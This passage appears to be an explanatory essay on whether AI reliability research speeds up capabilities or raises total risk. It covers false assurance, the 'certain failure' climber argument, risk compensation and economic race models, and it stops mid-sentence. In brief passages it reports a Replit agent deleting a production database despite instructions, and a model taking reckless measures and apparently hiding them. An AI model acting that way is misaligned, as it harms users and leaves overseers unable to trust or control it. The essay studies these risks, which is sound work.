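# Capabilities externalities of AI reliability research and the safety-capabilities balance criterion

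## What reliability research is and how it could speed up AI

Reliability research aims to make AI systems more dependable. Its goals include fewer errors, more consistent responses to repeated requests, stated confidence that matches the real chance of being right, and closer adherence to instructions. AI companies do this work because customers dislike erratic products. Many academics and safety researchers do it because they think systems that fail less often will hurt fewer people.

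Some safety researchers think this view overlooks how reliability research could speed up AI. A dependable system is easier to sell, and a training method that reduces mistakes may make a model more capable overall. If very capable AI poses its own dangers, such as helping people plan attacks or becoming impossible for humans to control, reliability research might bring those dangers sooner, and its net effect on safety could be negative.

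### Accuracy, reliability, safety and general capabilities

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew their account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They study agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software. Their account covers consistency (whether the same request gives the same result twice), robustness (whether performance survives a rephrased instruction or a failed connection) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its success). They also measure how bad the failures are. These measures differ from accuracy, which is the share of tasks the agent completes.

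A coding assistant that completes 70% of a programmer's tasks might be consistent or erratic. A consistent one might fix seven kinds of bug every time and fail on three kinds every time, so the programmer soon learns which three to fix herself. An erratic one might succeed at every task with probability 0.7 on each attempt, so she has to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times, estimating its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Over many runs, the consistent assistant scores 1, because p is always 0 or 1, and the erratic one scores 0.4², or 0.16. Both have an accuracy of 70%, so turning the erratic assistant into the consistent one would improve reliability without improving accuracy.

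Even if the 70% and the consistency stay fixed, the assistant's failures can differ in safety, in the narrow sense of how much harm they do. The assistant could leave a broken test behind, or it could wipe the customer database, as an assistant made by the software company Replit did to a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Rabanser and colleagues compute this kind of safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a grave violation has severity 1. An agent that does something grave in one task out of a hundred therefore still scores 0.99. They leave this figure out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

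General capabilities are performance on ordinary tasks of knowledge, reasoning and planning, which researchers usually summarise with scores on many benchmarks (standard test sets). If the company swaps in a model that can also draft contracts and plan chemistry experiments, but does the programmer's chores exactly as before, general capabilities have risen while the assistant is no more reliable at its job and no safer for her database. The new model could also be less safe in the hands of someone who wants to make a poison.

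*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is about that wider sense of safety. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another. Kroll and colleagues conclude that reliability is not safety, because reliability is a property of a component, while safety is a property of the whole system of machines, operators, companies and bystanders in which the component works. More accurate object recognition makes fewer mistakes, but it also makes surveillance more complete if the buyer uses it to watch people. In their account of Chernobyl, investigators found no single failed part, and the accident came from interactions between parts that worked as designed. Conversely, some organisations keep strong safety records with equipment they know to be unreliable, because staff check one another's work and treat small anomalies as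 warnings.

Kroll and colleagues write from the tradition of accident research and reject talk of existential risk from AI, but they agree on this point with the researchers who worry about speeding AI up.

There is also evidence that AI models can become more capable without becoming much more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and injected software faults with a probability of 20%. Overall reliability rose only a little over those two years, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general-assistant tasks. Calibration (the match between confidence and success) improved noticeably and rule violations fell, but consistency hardly changed, and smaller models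 were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evidence is narrow, because the study used only two benchmarks with one software set-up each. If gains in capability also brought reliability, dedicated reliability research would have little effect, good or bad. They apparently do not, so the research may make a difference.

On long tasks, reliability is hard to separate from capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing extreme risks from AI, count reliability in "nines", where a success probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. An agent that must get 100 steps right in a row, with independent errors and no chance to recover, finishes about 37% of the time with two nines per step and about 90% of the time with three. On a benchmark of long tasks, that extra nine would show up as a large jump in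 capability. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect.

### Three routes to harm

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work meant to improve safety. Suppose a researcher wants to improve model A on some safety measure. She might produce model B, which does better on that measure and is otherwise as capable as A, or model C, which does better on the measure and is also more capable in general. The extra capability in model C is a capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that it makes the overall effect on safety unclear, though they do not call it bad in itself.

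Reliability work can do harm through such a side effect or without changing general capabilities. The debate is mainly about three routes to harm: the deployment effect, technique spillover and false assurance.

The deployment effect works through revenue. A system that fails less attracts more users, and the developer uses their payments to buy more computing power, so a stronger model arrives sooner than it otherwise would. OpenAI describes part of this loop as its business model. Its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists revenue, real-world feedback and a clearer view of demand as results of adoption. In a January 2026 post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that "Revenue funds the next leap". OpenAI has investors to reassure, and these statements attribute adoption to capability and low cost without singling out reliability.

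The deployment effect matters only if unreliability is what keeps buyers away and the research reduces it sooner than the companies' own engineers would. The extra revenue must also increase spending on stronger models rather than replace money that investors would have provided. The evidence on whether unreliability deters buyers is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. They also observe that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability, because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. The effect should therefore be strongest where a company wants to remove the human reviewer, as in customer service or unattended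 office work.

Technique spillover is the reuse of a method developed for safety to make models more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes models towards outputs that people rate highly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that this tuning makes a model less prone to toxic language, a common safety measure, but also improves reasoning, planning and coding because users prefer smarter assistants. Truthfulness is also partly a capabilities goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika split it into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and point out that better accuracy plainly advances general capabilities. They advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

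Spillover matters only if the method improves performance on ordinary tasks as well as on the safety measure, and the developers who adopt it would not soon have found it, or something equally good, themselves. The second condition is harder to check. Commercial laboratories have a strong incentive to look for methods that please users, so a safety researcher who publishes one may have made it available years earlier or only a few weeks earlier.

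False assurance can arise without any gain in capability. When people see a system succeed repeatedly, they stop checking it and miss the failures that remain. Suppose an assistant makes 100 harmful errors in 10,000 actions and a reviewer catches 95 of them, so 5 get past her. Reliability work then cuts the errors to 10. If she grows bored and catches only 4 of those, 6 get past her, and the more reliable assistant does slightly more harm. The break-even point in this invented case is a catch rate of 50%. For false assurance to outweigh a reliability gain, the share of errors that reviewers miss has to grow by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks, or the remaining errors have to be much worse than the ones that went away.

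Kroll and colleagues cite long-standing research showing that human backups to automation grow complacent and lose track of the situation. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018, where footage from inside the car showed that the safety driver was poorly placed to take over. The crash is good evidence of complacency but weaker evidence that reliability caused it, since the car's recognition system failed. Kroll and colleagues also note that drivers may respond to seatbelts and other safety features by taking more risks.

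In a more recent example, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* credited the company's new model with "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" (alignment being the match between a system's behaviour and what its developers intend). Anthropic's staff had therefore come to use it more broadly than earlier models, with greater powers and less frequent human contact. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so. The company's own account supports the first half of the false-assurance argument, that dependability led to looser supervision. It does not establish that the looser supervision did more harm than the dependability prevented.

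The remaining errors may also be of a kind that reliability tests miss. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users do not share, and that companies could treat a good reliability score as enough to justify deployment. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reasons that systems that misbehave constantly will not find much use, because commercial success requires some alignment. He worries more about systems that would seek power in ways nobody intended but behave well enough to look attractive to deploy. On that view, ordinary unreliability is a warning sign, and research that removes it without fixing the underlying problem also removes the warning.

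In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work creates a false sense of safety and leads to earlier release. They answered that many companies had no credible safety effort that could create one, and advised the field to guard against the problem in future. That answer is now dated, at least for the largest developers, which publish long safety assessments with their models.

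### Why the matter is disputed

The problem goes back to the claim that greater intelligence can help or harm safety, which both critics and defenders of reliability work can use. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that an agent with a better model of the world is less likely to cause accidents it did not foresee, but is also more capable in general. An agent that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible mistakes, but it can also reach harder goals, including bad ones. They borrow an old distinction from moral philosophy between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can have intellectual virtues such as knowledge, quickness and rigour without being honest, just or kind.

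Claude Mythos Preview shows the same double effect in one model. In a separate risk report, Anthropic described it as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, but also as more capable and more autonomously used than any before it. Anthropic judged that it also carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights the mountaineering analogy Anthropic used to explain this. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because clients will follow a skilled guide onto harder ground. Anthropic decided against general release, citing the large increase in capabilities, so a developer can still choose not to release a more dependable model widely.

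Whether people think reliability research is good overall depends largely on which harms they have in mind, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree. For a hospital that fears a misread scan, or a bank that fears a wrong payment, fewer errors are almost entirely good. For someone who mainly fears deliberate misuse or loss of control, a more reliable system is also a more reliable tool for the wrong person. A stronger argument, which *AI Safety* (2024) illustrates with a climber who is certain to fall, is that safety measures can make the eventual disaster worse.

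They usually disagree about some of the facts too, above all about what AI companies would have done without the research. As a remedy, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose favouring work that improves the safety-capabilities balance, meaning work that raises safety by more than ordinary capability progress would have anyway. *Safetywashing* (2024) applies the same criterion to developers' public claims of improved safety.

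## The argument that making AI safer can raise total risk

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne came up with the example of the climber who is certain to fall. In *AI Safety*, they accept that AI threatens humanity and argue that, for this very reason, safety measures can do harm. They do not expect readers to like this conclusion, and they present it as a puzzle. The reasoning looks sound, so anyone who wants to keep defending safety work has to find a premise to reject.

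### The climber and the chalk

The argument is that safety work can raise total risk if it delays an AI system's failure without preventing it, because the system may be more capable by then and do more harm when it fails. Suppose a climber is certain to fall before she reaches the top of a cliff. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and help her get higher but would not stop her from falling eventually. A fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from near the top would kill her, so it is better not to give her the chalk.

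The AI version replaces height with power. Suppose we are sure that an AI system will eventually fail, that a failure will be worse the more powerful the system is, and that a safety measure will postpone the first failure until the system is more powerful. Then the measure makes the expected outcome worse.

Nobody is sure of all that, so Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne loosen it. There might be spikes and pillows at the foot of the cliff, so that a high fall could end softly. In the same way, a more powerful AI might help people build better defences. They therefore restate the argument in terms of what one should expect on average:

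1. Certain failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting worse: if you expect AI to have more power at its first failure, you should also expect a worse outcome.
3. Comparison: adding the safety measure raises the level of power at which you expect that first failure to happen.
4. Common decency: if you expect things to go worse when you do something than when you don't, you shouldn't do it.

The argument implies that you should not add the safety measure. The paper exempts ordinary precautions such as sterilising a scalpel, which does not lead to more dangerous scalpels. It concedes that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, but says the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh those crashes. It adds that there would be more reason to worry if aircraft were on their way to carrying millions of people each.

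The argument depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In a footnote, the paper defines failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and describes the choice of definition as delicate. If a single death were enough, the first failure would already have happened, since an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and an argument about postponing the first failure would give no guidance about what to do next. With a threshold of 10,000 deaths, the first failure still lies ahead, but it is much harder to be certain that it will happen. The higher threshold also undermines the analogy. According to the same footnote, the climber fails only if she falls to her death, so the four-foot fall that made it kind to withhold the chalk is not a failure. The AI equivalent of withholding the chalk is an earlier disaster that kills at least 10,000 people.

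### How certain is failure?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne sort the possible replies into optimism, mitigation and holism. They argue that optimism, which rejects the first premise, needs more than rarer disasters, because rarer disasters come later and so, by the second premise, are worse. An optimist has to believe that safety will improve faster than danger grows.

They give three reasons to doubt that it will. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a physical off-switch, and there is a limit to how reliable these can get. The second, the perfection barrier, is that safety needs precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Similarly, hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. The third,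 equilibrium fluctuation, is their answer to people who hope that AI itself will strengthen our defences. Even if protective and destructive power grow in step, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a swing towards destruction does more damage the later it comes.

If the chance of failure is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is about 37%, and over a long enough period failure becomes all but certain. But if the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% each year, the chance of never failing is about 82%. So failure is certain only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink towards zero fast enough. The bottlenecking argument is that it can't, which is plausible because people will always make mistakes. But the lowest achievable risk might be very small. At 0.01% a year, it takes about 6,900 years for the chance of a failure to reach one half, and the good done in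 those years should also count.

A single bottleneck also matters less when there are other defences. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive: science hits a barrier, the world bans dangerous research, powerful AI has goals that stop it from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable AI systems that would destroy us. Any one of these is enough. If each had an even chance of working and they were independent, all four would fail only about 6% of the time. Cappelen et al. make independence a condition and think each route faces serious obstacles. The catastrophe they consider here is also much worse than 10,000 deaths (extinction, near-extinction or the loss of human autonomy), so they can treat survival as possible without giving up the earlier claim that some failure is certain.

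### Softer landings and later falls

Mitigators accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that mitigation faces the same bottlenecks, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling it takes very fine control.

They also argue that mitigation can backfire by spreading out the possible dates of failure, even if the average date stays the same. Suppose that the damage equals the square of the number of years until failure. A failure that is sure to come in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If it is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average is 125. This result depends on damage growing ever faster without limit. If damage cannot exceed 100 units, because that represents human extinction, the average is only 62.5, and spreading out the dates helps. They acknowledge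 this problem but suggest that there may be no ceiling, since an AI could do worse things than kill everybody. Anyone who considers extinction the worst realistic outcome can reject that suggestion.

They make one large concession. If handles are fixed to the cliff, the climber is less likely to fall, and if she does fall, she can grab one to slow herself down. She may climb higher and still be better off on average. Some AI safety measures work the same way. Denying a coding assistant permission to delete the production database limits the damage from a failure, whenever it happens and however good the assistant has become at writing code.

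The third premise is also open to objection. In a brief online discussion of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, one commenter objected that the argument assumes its conclusion. That is a little unfair, because the premises are explicit and a reader can reject them, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the second and third. Another objection was that the climbing analogy leaves out a pause in AI development, the measure many safety advocates want most, which would be like a climber staying on a ledge and getting no higher. A third commenter observed that people are rushing ahead without any promising way of aligning AI, so they may not need chalk to keep climbing.

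In the story, the fall ends the climb, but an AI disaster might not end AI development. If it doesn't, a small early disaster adds to the large later one instead of replacing it. This is the point of the most persuasive form of holism, which considers the whole course of events and not just the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first disaster fifteen times as big, because the first attack will then be on the town, but you should obviously still save it.

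Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne agree about the village, but reply that with AI nobody can be certain that the later disasters will happen regardless, and that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself. They add that saving people along the way could bring the final disaster closer, because AI that seems safe attracts funding, which speeds up the development of dangerous AI. This deployment effect differs from the mechanism in the climbing story, where safety measures do harm by postponing failure.

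Much therefore depends on whether early disasters would make people more careful. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that people should use AI accidents to win support for a worldwide ban if they think a ban is the best hope of survival, but should work hard to prevent accidents if they think the best hope is reliable oversight. Using an accident after it has happened is very different from allowing one in the hope that it will be useful, because allowing one means accepting certain deaths for a lesson people might not learn.

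Other holists argue that AI will do enough good to outweigh its dangers. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider this a gamble, since one can imagine a new virus for every cure. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs the danger from a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) against the danger it could reduce from other technologies, such as synthetic biology. Delaying such an AI tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is large relative to all the others, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively small. So safety work that brings powerful AI forward isn't automatically bad, though someone who thinks AI is the greatest danger will still count that as a drawback.

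### When fewer failures per task means more failures

The worry about reliability research doesn't need a certain failure, or even a catastrophic one. The expected harm from a system in a given year is

expected harm = uses × failure rate × severity,

where severity is the average harm done by a failure. If reliability research halves the failure rate, total harm still goes up if uses × severity more than doubles. In general, if the research divides the failure rate by k, it backfires when uses × severity grows by a factor of more than k.

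Suppose an AI system carries out 1 million tasks a year and fails at 1% of them, or 10,000. Researchers halve the failure rate to 0.5%, and because customers like the improvement, they use the system for 3 million tasks a year. It now fails at 15,000 tasks a year, 5,000 more than before, even though each task is safer.

Suppose there is also a rare catastrophic failure that happens once in 100 million tasks and that the reliability work does not affect. The expected number of catastrophes per year is 0.01 at 1 million tasks a year and 0.03 at 3 million. The table shows the results for different levels of growth.

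| | Tasks per year | Failure rate | Ordinary failures | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Use grows by half | 1.5 million | 0.5% | 7,500 | 0.015 |
| Use doubles | 2 million | 0.5% | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| Use triples | 3 million | 0.5% | 15,000 | 0.03 |

In the row where use grows by half, ordinary failures fall by 2,500, but the expected number of catastrophes rises by 0.005. The research does net harm if one catastrophe is worse than 500,000 ordinary failures (2,500 divided by 0.005). If an ordinary failure costs $100, that threshold is $50 million. A lost database or a bad day for a bank may cost less than that. A pandemic would cost far more, so for people who have pandemics in mind, almost any growth in use will outweigh the gain in reliability.

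Total risk can also rise because failures become more severe. Once a system is dependable, its owner may move it from drafting emails to sending payments. If use grows by 40% and the average failure becomes 50% worse, total risk rises by 5% even if the failure rate halves (1.4 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.05).

The sum leaves out some things that favour reliability research. The extra 2 million tasks are presumably worth something to the people who ordered them, and people may have been doing them before. If they got 2% wrong, they made 40,000 mistakes, and the AI's 10,000 brought the total to 50,000. After the switch the total is 15,000. Counting only the AI's failures, which rise from 10,000 to 15,000, would hide this large improvement. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the catastrophes unless people doing these tasks also caused them occasionally.

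Catastrophes also probably do not occur at a fixed rate per task. A fixed rate may be roughly right for an agent that occasionally does something drastic during ordinary work, but the risk of a loss of control, or of a terrorist using AI to design a weapon, probably depends more on what the most capable system can do than on how many tasks it has performed. Reliability research would then matter mainly through the revenue it brings in and how developers use that money, which is the subject of economic models of races and of how firms allocate computing power. Whether greater reliability widens use as much as in the example is also an empirical question.

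### Risk compensation

Economists have studied a similar problem with cars, where drivers tend to take more risks when safety devices protect them. They call this risk compensation and usually measure it as an offset, the share of the expected safety gain that people's behaviour cancels. In the table above, halving the failure rate should have prevented 5,000 failures. When use grows by half, it prevents only 2,500, an offset of 50%. When use doubles, the offset is 100%. Safety work increases total failures only if the offset is above 100%, as it is when use triples and the offset reaches 200%.

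Sam Peltzman made the classic claim in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the safety devices that the law required. Peltzman concluded that offsetting effects canceled virtually all of this benefit, so the rules had not reduced deaths. Some of his data also suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars at the expense of pedestrians.

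Later estimates of the effect range from almost no offset to an almost complete one. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat-belt laws and found that they reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign that drivers became more careless. Clifford Winston and colleagues (2006) studied airbags and antilock brakes, found no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. None of these studies showed that a safety device had increased total deaths, so the car literature gives much better support for discounting the benefits of reliability research than for claiming that the research does net harm.

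Cars may be a poor guide to the size of the offset for AI, though. A driver with better brakes can still drive only so many hours a day, and she risks her own life. A company can triple the number of tasks it gives an AI system in a month, and the failures may harm its customers or strangers, who are more like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study than the drivers.

### False assurance and problems nobody can see

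Risk compensation changes how much people use a system, false assurance changes how carefully they watch it, and the two effects multiply. Suppose reviewers used to miss 10% of an assistant's errors. Reliability work halves the error rate, use grows by 30%, and the reviewers, who now see fewer errors, start to miss 20%. The number of errors that get past them rises by 30% (1.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.3), although use grew by much less than the doubling it would take to cancel out the halved error rate. A company can measure all of these numbers, at least for errors that are eventually discovered.

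Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, extends the idea from reviewers to company leaders and governments. Dai calls a safety problem legible if leaders can understand it and so are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. If they can't see or understand a problem, it is illegible, and they are likely to allow deployment anyway. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, at least as far as human extinction is concerned, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

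Reliability is one of the most legible AI problems, because customers notice when a product gives wrong answers. If Dai is right, reliability research is therefore among the worst kinds of safety work.

The argument depends on leaders being cautious about problems they can see. One commenter doubted that they are, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy systems despite obvious problems, solving those problems does little to speed up deployment and prevents some harm. But developers do sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. So the argument probably works for some developers and some problems, and it is weakest for the least careful companies, which would have deployed anyway.

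Another commenter distrusted any argument of the form "if we improve X, people will respond badly, so let's not improve X". Dai replied that researchers who make AI more capable could use the same defense, because a dangerous system does no harm until somebody else deploys it. Still, making a model more capable adds to the danger more directly than making it more reliable, which adds to it only if other people react in a particular way.

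Dai also considers a reply based on the views of Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF. Aligning today's models is a visible problem, but people may have to solve it to learn how to align much more powerful ones. This seems right for at least some work, but reliability researchers would have to explain what their work teaches that helps with aligning those more powerful models, and why developers wouldn't have learned it anyway while improving their products.

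Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the goal of alignment itself gives false assurance, because people confuse controlling a superintelligent AI with being safe from it. He thinks the danger is the power such a system gives to whoever uses it, including people who want to make a virus. Safeguards on one company's model don't remove that power, because others can build a version without them. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. He also argues that alignment makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

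Nielsen concludes that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. His case is strongest if the main fear is misuse. If the main fear is an AI that pursues its own goals, alignment addresses the danger directly, and he accepts that it reduces that risk, at least in the short term. One would then have to weigh that reduction against the speed-up, and he estimates neither.

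### The case for stopping safety research

Some contributors to AI safety forums conclude that safety research should stop, or at least that researchers should keep their results secret. They argue that today's AI systems fail in ways people can see and manage, and that fixing those failures will leave only ones that nobody can understand or predict. They add that this work provides AI companies with a valuable service.

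The best reply compares the sizes of the two effects. Suppose capabilities researchers outnumber equally talented safety researchers ten to one. If all the safety researchers switched to capabilities work, they would speed it up by no more than 10%, and the accidental effect of their safety research should be smaller still. If they stayed in safety but stopped publishing, and this halved their productivity, safety research would slow down by 50%. Publishing is therefore the better choice unless a year of faster capability progress does several times as much harm as a year of safety research does good.

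This is a strong answer to technique spillover but a weaker one to the deployment effect, because it is based on the number of researchers and ignores customers. A small team that solves the one problem keeping a product off the market can bring in far more money than its size suggests. The numbers are also averages, and a few safety methods may have sped up AI development much more than the rest.

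Stopping reliability research probably would not have the intended effect either. Companies that could not make their products more reliable might put more effort into making them more capable. Leaving obvious failures in place would not guarantee that they came first or served as a warning, because dangerous failures that nobody understands can exist alongside them. Engineers also usually learn to solve hard problems by solving easier ones.

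Those who want to stop answer that this last habit works only if there is time to finish. Researchers have to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe before anyone builds it, and general progress in the right direction doesn't guarantee that they will. This is a reason to be selective about safety research, and the more careful critics ask only for that. Dai wants people to work on the problems that leaders overlook. Nielsen wants researchers to ask whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defences in the rest of society.

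## Economic models of safety work that also advances capability

The case against reliability research rests partly on a prediction about how developers respond when safety becomes cheaper or better. They could continue at the same speed with less risk, or use the improvement to go faster. Several economic models of AI races are relevant to that choice. Another model, published by the economist Li Gan in 2026, deals directly with safety work that also makes AI more capable.

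### What racing developers do with better safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known race model in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, in which each firm has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be. Being careful slows a firm down, so firms are tempted to be less careful, and each firm that does so pushes its competitors to do the same.

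In this model, a firm's safety level, s, is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins, and its score is its capability minus s. The firm with the highest score wins and gets 1, the others get 1 − e, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much firms mind losing to one another, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader is ahead in capability by a gap Δ, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Overtaking gives the runner-up an expected payoff of about s − Δ, and staying behind gives it s(1 − e). The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader has to keep s no higher than Δ/e to stay ahead. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's s is 0.2 and the chance of a disaster is 80%.

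If a research advance halves the speed a firm loses per unit of safety, the limit doubles to 2Δ/e. In the example, s rises to 0.4 and the chance of a disaster falls to 60%. The leader gives up as much speed as before, so the whole improvement goes into lower risk. But if there is no gap between the two leading firms, both cut safety to zero, however little speed they would lose by keeping it. A side effect on capability also changes the risk only if it changes the gap, so an equal gain for every firm leaves the risk the same, while a gain that helps the runner-up catch up raises it.

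*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance improves a developer's chance of winning, and safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. A developer's performance is p = B·Xₚ^β, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ), where Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power it uses for performance and safety. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. The exponent θ sets the safety tax, which is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

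Their first result is that cheaper compute, which lets every developer do more safety and performance work, improves safety if θ is smaller than α/β and harms it if θ is larger. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and every developer quadruples both kinds of spending, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 41% when θ is 0.5 and fall by about 29% when θ is 1.5. In the second case, the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety spending removes.

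Jensen and colleagues found that a small subsidy to one developer can also reduce safety, while a subsidy so large that nobody else can compete makes the risk of a disaster arbitrarily low, because the favoured developer no longer has to hurry. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety.

Jensen and colleagues vary the price of compute, not the quality of safety research, but their equations can also be used to study the second. Take two identical developers, with α, β and θ all equal to 0.5 and a disaster that loses each of them half the value of the prize. Each starts with a 90% chance of causing no disaster, so the combined risk is 19%. Then a discovery triples A, the productivity of safety spending. If the developers changed nothing else, the combined risk would fall to 7.0%. But in the new equilibrium they cut their safety compute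 by 44% and raise their performance compute by 25%, so the risk falls only to about 9.7%. They give up about 23% of the possible risk reduction in exchange for performance, a loss known as the offset in research on car safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Below a critical market size, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, while above it they race even though they expect to lose by getting there. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of the critical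 size the market is on.

This model comes closest of these to the deployment effect, because revenue from a more reliable product is an extra resource. Depending on the market, that revenue could make AGI safer or more dangerous.

Faster safety progress may not stop a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between zero, which is a pause, and one. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily whatever the firms do. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the risk grows in proportion to that firm's distance above the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

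*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises another of Fudenberg and Koh's results, that low risk sustains permanent racing and high risk rules it out. So research that made disasters less likely could start a race that the higher risk had prevented. The firms in this model count only their own losses, and Fudenberg and Koh note that a slower pace is easier to sustain if firms also count society's losses.

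*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people take risks in response to competition, as all these models assume. The experiment recruited 338 people online and paired them as companies racing to develop a technology. In each of at least five rounds, a player could choose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The player who got further won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of Unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Neither preregistered hypothesis held up. Players chose Unsafe about equally often in the 60% and 90% groups, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The claim in the title comes from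 a later, exploratory analysis, whose most robust finding was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more, but the estimated effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt other people.

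### Gan's model of a single laboratory

In race models, safety and speed usually compete for the same resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds the possibility that safety work speeds up capability research. The model covers one leading laboratory over a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the laboratory puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

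A regulator wants to lower the probability of a catastrophe, which here means a permanent loss of human control over AI. It may reduce service to customers only by a certain amount, which Gan calls the service budget, and it may not delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the laboratory.

Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

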